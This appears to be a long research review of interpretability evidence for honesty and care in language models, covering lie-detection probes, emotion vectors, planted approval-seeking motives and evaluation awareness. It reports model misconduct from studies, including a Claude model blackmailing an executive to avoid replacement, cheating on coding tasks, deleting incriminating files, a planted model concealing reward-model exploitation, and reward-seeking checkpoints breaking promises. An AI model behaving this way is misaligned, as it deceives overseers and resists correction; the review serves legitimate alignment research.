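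The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. One of the trained models believed it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. When the researchers used a prompt to produce the same lie, the Apollo probe still performed at chance, so it couldn't detect that kind of lie whether it came from training or from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lie, which suggests that the training caused its failure.

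von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes actually track. They had three models answer factual questions both as the usual assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say. A flat-earther's line is closer to the actor's than to a lie, though it could misinform a user just as badly.

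The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the chance that the probe rates a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, with instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
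| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe can succeed in the first column of results by recognising the character's prompt, and two of the probes failed once both answers had the same prompt. For the last column, the researchers told the model to put its answer in square brackets, then compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square brackets. The four earlier probes nearly always scored the wrong sum as more truthful, so they were responding strongly to whether an answer followed the instruction.

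Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the bottom row, on data they designed to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is more impressive. But in the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 when both answers had the character's prompt. Some factor that nobody has identified yet must also be distorting its output.

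*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models were small, and every lie was told on instruction. Translation leaves the instruction to lie in place, so a probe that tracked the instruction rather than the lying could transfer just as well.

A truth probe is also weak against someone like Bronston, whose answer was misleading but true. Berger tested probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. For a Llama model, a probe trained on bare statements flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. A probe trained on statements that answered a question in a dialogue flagged 74% of the misleading answers and 7% of the honest ones. The second probe may be detecting answers that don't fit their question rather than an intention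 to mislead. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was a remark about the prey of African predators. Honest but irrelevant answers would be a useful control.

### Who decides what counts as a lie

All these scores depend on someone first deciding which answers were lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule that counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This rule assumes that the model still believed the right answer when it replied, and it does not account for what the model was trying to do.

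In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider the difficulty of finding confirmed examples of strategic deception the main obstacle to progress. Researchers need such examples to score a detector, but to confirm that an example is deceptive, they need to know what the model believes and wants, which the detector was supposed to help them find out.

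Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which a label of dishonesty can be wrong, two of which are that the behaviour may be a reflex and that the model may be playing a part. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they will think, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be no more calculating. As an example of playing a part, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a prompt that cast it as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. Its reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, but the benchmark that supplied the prompt would label the reply dishonest.

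Alternatively, the prompt may have changed the model's belief. After Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, although it readily dropped less plausible roles, so it may have been sincerely wrong. The same doubt applies to the flattering answers that Ying and colleagues collected after a user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and then stated an answer. Some of these models may have come to believe the user, in which case they weren't lying and the truth probes were right not to flag them.

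People can avoid this problem with animals because they can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a chatbot, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and its only actions are the statements whose honesty is in question.

Cooney and colleagues went further than most to establish what their models believed. They trained a model to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the speaker's gender affects the spelling, it used the feminine forms. Across a set of such indirect tests, the better of their two base models acted in line with the hidden belief 78% of the time. But they point out that showing a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method already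 catches. The French spelling is also much better evidence of what the model believed than of its aim. Its denial might have been an attempt to mislead the user or just a reply it had learned to give.

### What positive evidence would look like

Even if a good deception detector found nothing, that would be only weak evidence of honesty, because a model that wants approval has no reason to deceive anyone while its graders reward the truth. Similarly, the lack of visible effort in Greene and Paxton's honest subjects did not show why they were honest.

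Better evidence would show that what the model represents as true determines what it says, whatever it stands to gain by lying. Suppose that a researcher can set the model's representation $t$ of whether some claim $p$ is true. For a given reward $r$ and a given chance $c$ that someone checks the answer, she measures

$$H(r, c) = P(\text{asserts } p \mid t \leftarrow \text{true}) - P(\text{asserts } p \mid t \leftarrow \text{false})$$

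$H$ should stay high in an honest model even when a lie would earn a reward and nobody could detect it, but fall in a model that tells the truth for approval. She would then remove the model's representation of being checked, which should make no difference to an honest model. Refusals need separate treatment, because an honest person can decline to answer. To deal with answers like Bronston's, she would also have to measure what a listener would conclude. Berger suggests looking for the model's representation of what other people believe.

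Researchers have tested parts of this. Marks and Tegmark set something like $t$ and changed what a model treated as true. Ying and colleagues got much smaller effects when they steered a Llama model as it answered factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong one's by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The direction that tracks truth most broadly may therefore contribute little to what the model says. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it.

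Von Klinski and colleagues tested a reward for lying, though for a different purpose, by showing a model a scoring rule that favoured false answers and examples that followed it. The model became more likely to give a false answer than a true one, while several probes still distinguished true answers from false ones almost perfectly. The truth representation evidently did not determine the model's answer. But the prompt had in effect set up a game with its own rules, in which a false answer need not mislead anyone.

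None of these experiments changed the truth representation when a lie was both profitable and undetectable, and none removed the model's representation of being checked. Writing in the prompt that nobody will check the answer would not be enough, because the model might still represent a check as likely.

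## Internal evidence for care

A caring model is motivated by whether the user does well. Care is easy to confuse with recognising someone's state or answering in a fitting tone. A con man may quickly notice that a widow is lonely, and a funeral director uses a fitting tone all day with families he will never think about again. Someone can also care without the tone. A brusque nurse might snap at a patient and then stay two hours past her shift to find him a bed.

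To care for a patient who needs a bed, a nurse has to notice the need. Similarly, a model's care for a user would have to work through a causal chain in which the user's situation affects the model's internal representation of the user, and that representation affects the model's choice of response. Evidence for care should cover the whole chain and show that the model favours whatever does the user good. Most experiments so far test only part of the chain.

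### What a model assumes about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, studied how several open models represent a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Real data about users are scarce, so they had ChatGPT and Llama play users from different backgrounds. Linear probes trained on these conversations could tell the users apart. The gender probe also correctly classified 89.5% of real Reddit commenters who had stated their gender.

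The researchers then shifted the models' activations along the probes' directions while the models answered 120 requests. This had the same effects on the answers as telling the models about the user in the prompt. When the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items a model suggested also changed gradually.

This is good evidence that a model's representation of the user affects the content of its answers as well as their style, but much weaker evidence of care. If a model suggests cheaper gifts to someone it represents as poor, it may be trying to save that person money or applying a stereotype. Chen and colleagues also studied demographic attributes, and two users of the same age and income can need very different things.

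While building a dashboard in 2024 that showed users what a chatbot assumed about them, members of the same group found that the probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the best ones for changing the model's behaviour. The most accurate probe for a user's need may therefore not give the right direction for editing the model's representation of that need.

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* comes closer to studying needs, because it examines what a model represents about the user's knowledge, intentions, emotions and beliefs. Activity in these subspaces predicted which prompts the model would refuse, and changing that activity altered what the model inferred about the user. But refusing a user because of their apparent intentions is closer to caution than to care, and emotions are not the same as needs, since a calm user can be in serious trouble.

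A model might also treat a user badly because it has misjudged them. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues had models state their assumptions about people who asked questions such as "am I in the wrong?" in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026). The most common two-word phrase in these assumptions was "seeking validation". The researchers suspect that models underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance. They also report evidence that such assumptions causally influence sycophancy.

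A flattering answer could come from a model that wants approval or from one that wants to help but has misread the request. Correcting the misreading would not distinguish the two, because a model that wanted approval would also become candid once it believed the user wanted candour. A better test is a user who wants reassurance but needs a warning, because the two motives would then lead to different answers.

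### Recognising a feeling

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, represents what people feel, using short descriptions of situations that people had labelled with one of ten emotions. The best probe identified the emotion in 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 10% for guessing. But a classifier that used only the words, without the model, reached 54.6%.

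So most of the probe's success could have come from vocabulary. Some descriptions name the feeling ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion"), but others don't ("Passing of my mother"). The nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance with 800 test descriptions, and some categories, such as "afraid" and "terrified", are hard to separate. Still, the gap is only modest evidence that the model recognises feelings that the words alone don't reveal.

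Bollepally and colleagues also had the model write 200 short replies. While writing, the model gave words related to the user's emotion 1.89 times as much attention as the user's other words, though all of the user's words together received only 5.8% of the attention. Attention measures how much the model draws on each word, and the researchers do not treat it as a causal explanation of the reply. A better test would be to remove the emotional words' influence and check whether the reply changed.

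Average similarity to the direction for users' emotions fell from 0.239 in their messages to 0.125 in the replies. It fell most for furious and angry users and rose for grateful ones. This pattern could reflect a fitting tone rather than a loss of emotional information, since a friend would share someone's gratitude but stay calm when they were furious.

### Leaving a task to help someone

Willingness to give something up is better evidence of care than tone. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) looked in the activations of three small models for a direction that represents willingness to abandon a requested goal when someone needs help. Two large models wrote 50 pairs of texts about five scenarios. In one scenario, a player who is supposed to collect coins sees somebody being harassed. The instructions were to prioritise compassion in one text of each pair and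 efficiency in the other. Cadile then took the average difference in the small models' activations between the two kinds of text.

On 15 pairs that Cadile had held back, each model's direction, at its best layer, ranked an empathic text above a non-empathic one at least 99.6% of the time. But the test was small and easy. About 5% of random directions ranked the texts correctly at least 85.7% of the time, so the two kinds of text must have differed in many ways. Deleting 41 words such as "compassion" made no difference, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the directions only detected those words.

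Cadile suggests that the direction may measure "absence of task focus" instead of empathy. This is because all the texts in a further test of Phi-3, one of the three models, had negative scores, and the empathic ones were only less negative. The sign means little, since the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. But the non-empathic texts were written to focus on the task, which is a better reason for the same suspicion. Scoring a text in which the player gets bored and wanders off would show whether the direction measures empathy or the absence of task focus.

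In that further test, Phi-3's scores for 12 texts correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of empathy. The other two models' probes showed almost no agreement on the same texts (−0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this to differences in the structure of the models' activation spaces. However, the three models' activation vectors have different lengths, so each probe presumably read its own model's activations. If the probes all measured empathy, they should have given similar scores. The disagreement suggests that they measured different things, although 12 texts provide only weak evidence.

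Steering worked less well than detection. It succeeded 65.3% of the time in a Qwen model and 61.7% in Phi-3. In Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training, adding the direction worked 94.4% of the time, but subtracting it produced empty or garbled text. Cadile generated only five answers per condition. Steering Phi-3 also took a vector nearly four times as large as the average gap between the two kinds of text at its best layer for detection.

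In the coin scenario, Qwen offered to intervene when Cadile added the direction. When Cadile subtracted it, the model mentioned the harassment but went on collecting coins. The direction changed the model's choice, not only its tone, so it partly passes the test of role. But the coins have value only within the story. The direction also came from texts written under opposite instructions, so it may represent the instruction to put people first.

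### The parts of an empathic reply

"Empathy" may not correspond to a single direction. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a scheme for scoring peer support that separates reacting with emotion, interpreting the person's situation, and inviting them to say more. They made a steering vector for each component in three open models.

Each vector raised the score for its own component but also changed the scores for the others. In Llama, the vector for inviting people to say more raised that score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.225. In all three models, the vectors for interpreting and inviting pointed partly in opposite directions. Steering along one "empathy direction" may therefore strengthen one part of empathy while weakening another.

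The researchers also instructed the models to play various people, such as a cynical person or a psychotherapist. This changed the empathy scores considerably, but the three vectors together captured only about 3% of the resulting change in activations (measured by squared length). Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so the vectors are relevant, but most of the change is in other directions.

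Automated raters produced all of these scores, with no human judges, and even perfect scores would describe only the wording of the replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that models from three families follow much the same pattern when they comfort someone. They first paraphrase and validate what the person said, then alternate advice and information with references to the person's experience and occasional further support. The template does not rule out care, since a good doctor may have a routine too, but it means that a model can produce a well-liked reply to almost any trouble by following one pattern.

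### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed internal evidence on warmth comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get a vector for each emotion, they took its average and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral texts, so that the vectors would pick up less unrelated material.

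One test of whether the vectors respond to meaning changed only a single number in the prompt, the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In one version, the user said they felt great and asked for more, and the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. This is better evidence of recognition than a probe for labelled emotions, because the wording hardly changed and the user didn't express any fear.

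Next, the researchers tested whether the vectors influence what the model prefers. They had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, in 4,032 comparisons, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

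The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, each vector's steering effect closely tracked its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). The vectors therefore influence the model's stated preferences, though the model gave up nothing by choosing one letter over another. The result also doesn't show whom the preference is meant to benefit. Preferring an activity because it seems blissful is closer to wanting a pleasant task than to wanting someone else's life to go well.

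Hong (2026) repeated this first part of the study with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The reproduction met 9 of 11 criteria, including a correlation between emotions and preferences, but steering affected the model's behaviour differently.

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that held the assistant's emotional state, although the model could keep track of one by attending to earlier parts of the conversation. Care for a person normally lasts longer than a sentence, but it need not be active all the time, so the lack of persistent activity is at most weak evidence against care.

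The researchers also found that steering affected misconduct. An early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" increased that rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

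The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve legitimately. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model steered towards desperation sometimes cheated while its reasoning looked composed. An emotion vector can therefore change a model's choice without changing its tone. If "loving" worked the same way and favoured the user's welfare, it would be a good candidate for care.

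### "Loving" as care or as habit

Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight prompts for which they expected the reply to express a different emotion from the user's. In all eight, the "loving" vector was substantially more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotions better than the earlier activity did. The researchers suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses.

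One user is ignoring chest pains, another has to write a boring sales report, and a third, who doesn't need anything, has just learned that honey from Egyptian tombs is still edible. If the vector tracks concern for the user's good, its activation should rise much more for the user with chest pains than for the other two. A similar rise in all three cases would suggest that the vector tracks the tone the assistant uses with everyone.

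The experiment was not designed to settle this, and the vector could have risen by very different amounts across the eight cases. Researchers could compare those amounts with independent ratings of how much each user needs help. Even an equal rise could reflect a kind of goodwill, since a good doctor is well disposed to every patient, including the healthy ones. The evidence for care would then have to come from something that varies with the patient, such as how much effort the doctor makes.

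The effects on sycophancy are harder to reconcile with care, since someone who cares about a friend is sometimes more willing to tell them unwelcome things. *The Geometry of Yes*, which builds on the Claude study, links the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors to sycophancy and reports that suppressing such positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. A possible clue to this link is that the "loving" vector reduces the likelihood of words useful for expressing doubt, such as "supposedly" and "allegedly".

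*The Geometry of Yes* also describes new experiments on a Qwen and a Gemma model. Steering them towards a mixture of the happy, loving and proud directions made them agree more often with delusions, bad business ideas and other doubtful claims. The researchers suspected that approval-seeking was responsible, so they made another direction from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Steering with that direction also increased sycophancy, from about 20% to about 80% in Qwen. But after they removed the part it shared with the positive emotions, steering with the remainder reduced sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm.

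The conclusion that approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy goes further than the experiment allows. The approval-seeking direction came from stories about characters who want approval, so it may represent the idea of approval-seeking rather than the motive. A model could seek approval without representing that idea, just as Chalmers's flatterer needs no concept of flattery. It is also unclear how much approval-seeking remains after the subtraction. The experiment does show that steering can reduce sycophancy without making a model cold.

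Training for warmth gives further evidence that a model can sound warm without serving the user's good. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer replies. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the problem was worse when users expressed vulnerability. The team's own summary (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) adds that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. A more caring model should have tried harder to be accurate when the user was vulnerable. However, these models were trained for a tone, so the result doesn't show that a model that is warm for other reasons lacks care.

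Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters may partly represent having few options left. On this hypothesis, the emotion vectors capture only part of a richer representation of situations, which drives the behaviour. This would easily explain the honey case, because the "loving" vector might only indicate that an assistant is about to answer a person.

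Peiris's evidence comes mainly from Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, although desperation tended to precede cheating. In another case, activation of the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, but people are often pleased with incorrect proofs. The situational hypothesis is also very flexible, since almost any behaviour fits some description of the situation.

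Peiris proposes a useful check, measuring the emotion vectors in the cover-ups that Anthropic analysed with autoencoder features. If the vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, they would fail to capture something important. But neither hypothesis settles the main question about care, which is whether the model's representation of the user's situation leads it to help. A caring model has to represent that situation in either case.

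### Changing the need without changing the words

A direct test would change how much the model represents the user as needing help, while keeping the text the same, and measure whether the model gives up something to help. Suppose a model handles delivery problems for a pharmacy. It has a limited number of actions and earns a point for each case it closes. A customer writes, "My prescription hasn't arrived. Could someone look into it?" The model can close the case with a standard apology, or it can trace the parcel, which uses up the actions it needs for several other cases.

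The customer doesn't say in the message whether one dose is left or thirty. To find how the model represents need, a researcher could use other conversations in which people state how urgent their problem is. These should cover heating, rent and food as well as medicine, so that she doesn't find a direction that represents pharmacies instead of need. She could then set the representation of need to high or low while the model processes the message about the prescription, and count how often the model traces the parcel.

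She should also vary the user's represented distress separately, because upset people are often in need and a model could respond only to the upset. The informative cases are those in which the two differ:

| What the researcher sets | Habitual warmth | Response to distress | Response to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| High distress, low need | Kind apology | Traces the parcel | Kind apology |
| Low distress, high need | Kind apology | Kind apology | Traces the parcel |

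The kind of help should also follow the need. If the researcher changed the represented need from getting the parcel to knowing what to do about a missed dose, a caring model should stop tracing the parcel and refer the customer to a pharmacist. She can also raise the number of cases the model must sacrifice to help. A caring model might stop helping at some point, but it should sacrifice more cases when the need is greater.

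Editing the representation may fail because the model can reread the message and work out the need again. An ambiguous message makes this less likely, since nothing in it contradicts the edit. The researcher can check whether the edit worked by asking the model how soon the customer will run out of medicine. She can also compare the effect of the edit with the effect of stating the need in the message, as Chen and colleagues did.

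Cadile's experiment suggests another control. The edit might only weaken the model's pursuit of its score, so that it traces the parcel without responding to the need. To test for this, the researcher should also give the model something pointless to do, such as reformatting old records. It would sometimes do this if it had only lost focus on the task, but not if it was responding to the need.

If the model passed, habitual warmth would be a poor explanation of its help, but approval-seeking could still explain it, since graders might reward such help.

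## Telling a value from a rival motive

Approval-seeking could explain most good behaviour in training, because developers design the grading to reward it. Caution is another rival motive. A model that suspects a test might behave well to avoid doing anything that would look bad.

The table gives the probability that a model tells a user an unwelcome truth if it is moved by honesty or by either of these rivals. The numbers are invented.

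| Situation | Honesty | Approval-seeking | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The model believes its grader rewards comforting falsehoods | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The model could gain by lying and believes nobody is watching | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that honesty and approval-seeking are equally likely. If an honest model answers an ordinary question truthfully with probability 0.99, and an approval-seeking model does so with probability 0.98, one truthful answer raises the odds of honesty to about 1.01 to 1. A hundred in a row raise them to about 2.8 to 1. A single truthful answer from a model that believes its grader prefers falsehoods would raise them from even to 4.5 to 1. The hundred ordinary answers are even weaker evidence than this suggests, because they depend on a difference of one percentage point that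 nobody could know in advance. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same hundred answers would favour approval-seeking.

To distinguish honesty from caution, the researcher has to change whether the model believes anyone is watching, because changing what the grader rewards doesn't separate the two.

### Planting the rival

Researchers can check whether a method tells motives apart by training a known motive into a network. This is more direct than the approach of Hein's team, who gave people different histories.

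In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a form of approval-seeking in a Claude model and had four teams investigate it. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit flaws they had left out of this second stage, which a set of separately trained habits would not explain.

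Asking such a model about its goals is of little use. Marks and colleagues had more success when they took it out of its usual role. It revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a passage about an assistant that was behaving strangely.

Other Anthropic researchers looked inside the model, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 10 million features. One feature represented the flaws described in the invented study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 when the same questions appeared without the conversation format. Weakening this feature and several related ones changed quite different behaviours. The probability that the model would add a final, unrequested verse about writing the poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The share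 of answers about law schools that ended with advice to vote or to call the emergency services fell from 98% to 6%.

When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because training had connected ordinary cooking features directly to that word. The features for the flaws contributed only a little, although strongly suppressing them still changed the answer to vegetables. A habit and a planted motive therefore both favoured the same answer, and the contribution of each could be estimated.

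This is good evidence that one state influenced several behaviours. It is weaker evidence that the researchers could have discovered an unknown motive, because they knew what they were looking for and had included the invented documents in the data used to find the features. The features might also represent a list of things to do rather than a desire for high scores. However, training made the model more likely to exploit new flaws it learned about only during a conversation, which is evidence against the list explanation.

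Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same motive in Llama 3.3 70B and searched for it with an autoencoder that was not trained on the documents. They found a feature that was active when the model exploited several different flaws and when it read about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama, the feature was mostly active on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it. They did not report changing the feature to see what it did.

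### Describing activations in words

Automated auditors had found the planted motive in the Claude model when they had an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, and failed when they had one trained without them. This raises the worry that the autoencoder served mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried natural-language autoencoders, which do not require such documents. The model that describes an activation $h$ in a short text $z$ and the one that rebuilds $h$ from the text both start as copies of the model under study. Training minimises the average error

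$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^{2}$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The versions they tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, especially if they recur at neighbouring words.

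An auditing agent that could only talk to the planted model and read these descriptions sometimes identified the hidden motive. Typically, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known flaws in reward models. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same general data had features for chocolate in recipes, but none for the flaws. However, the describing model started as a copy of the planted one, which had been trained on the documents, so it could have supplied the explanation from its own knowledge. The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those of activations two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular flaws but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

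The method can also change what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did when steered with a random vector.

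This nearly meets the test of discrimination, because the edit targeted what the model represented as rewarded, and the model's choice changed accordingly. But the result depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model. The model could also have read the formula as an instruction from the developer, in which case it was putting the developer ahead of the user rather than pursuing reward.

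### Setting the grader against the user

Another drawback of writing the grader's preference into a prompt is that a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented articles, memos and papers. The documents described what various parties preferred but not how any model behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

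It wasn't enough to teach a model that its grader preferred something. In early trials, models inferred that other parties must want the same thing, so following the grader's preference could have been an attempt to serve the user. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' shorter account (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the measure is

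$$\text{gap} = r(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - r(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $r$ is how often a copy shows some behaviour $f$. In the first copy, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. In the second copy, their preferences are reversed.

They applied this to checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its coding assignment. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

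| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that cared about keeping its word would break the promise about equally often in both columns. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, though it would look honest to someone who saw only the 9%. Its preferences about trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code, also followed the grader more than the early checkpoint's did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little over training, so the late checkpoint had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

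To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers think they trained this version less successfully, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but a method biased towards finding grader-pleasing could produce the same result. A model trained by a separate organisation, Redwood Research, provided a better check. It had learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for this model, against 33 for the original model.

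All of this evidence is behavioural. Fine-tuning changed the models internally, but the researchers only counted what the models did afterwards and didn't locate a state that favoured approval. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues do cite internal evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. One would expect this if the model had been earning part of its reward by working out what the grader would score highly.

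### Suspecting a test

A model could notice that a scenario is artificial and do exactly what it would have done anyway. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about oversight that lies outside a scenario's story, and distinguishes it from behaving better because the model knows it is being tested. Researchers can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested to find out whether the suspicion affects its behavior.

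Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment with 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it was probably being tested. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions related to tests, fiction or fakery, one at a time. Each change made the model mention tests less often, and some led it to misbehave, in at most 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features never led to misbehavior. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any steering.

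If caution were the only thing keeping the model honest, suppressing it should have had a much larger effect, but it had no effect in a set of scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. But the suppression might instead have changed the model's behaviour by impairing its reasoning. In one case, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which was unusual even for misbehaviour. A direction for fakery might also overlap with one for ethical behaviour, although the prompts used to make some of the directions didn't mention good or bad conduct.

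The same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 produced smaller effects. Suppressing one of four directions moderately increased the model's willingness to cooperate with misuse, while its rates of sycophancy and helping to deceive users stayed near zero. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests, or that it may spot misuse partly by considering whether a situation is genuine. On the second reading, suspicion that a situation is staged doesn't compete with good values, just as a bank clerk may question whether a customer's story is staged because she wants to protect someone from fraud.

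These small effects would be more reassuring if steering had removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, steering nearly eliminated its remarks about being tested, but a tool that interprets activations still found signs of suspicion in a fairly high share of transcripts. The model could therefore have behaved well because it was still cautious.

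Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for this unspoken suspicion in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations showed it, and both were about designing evaluations. No one can check the descriptions directly against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the suspicion they measured changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

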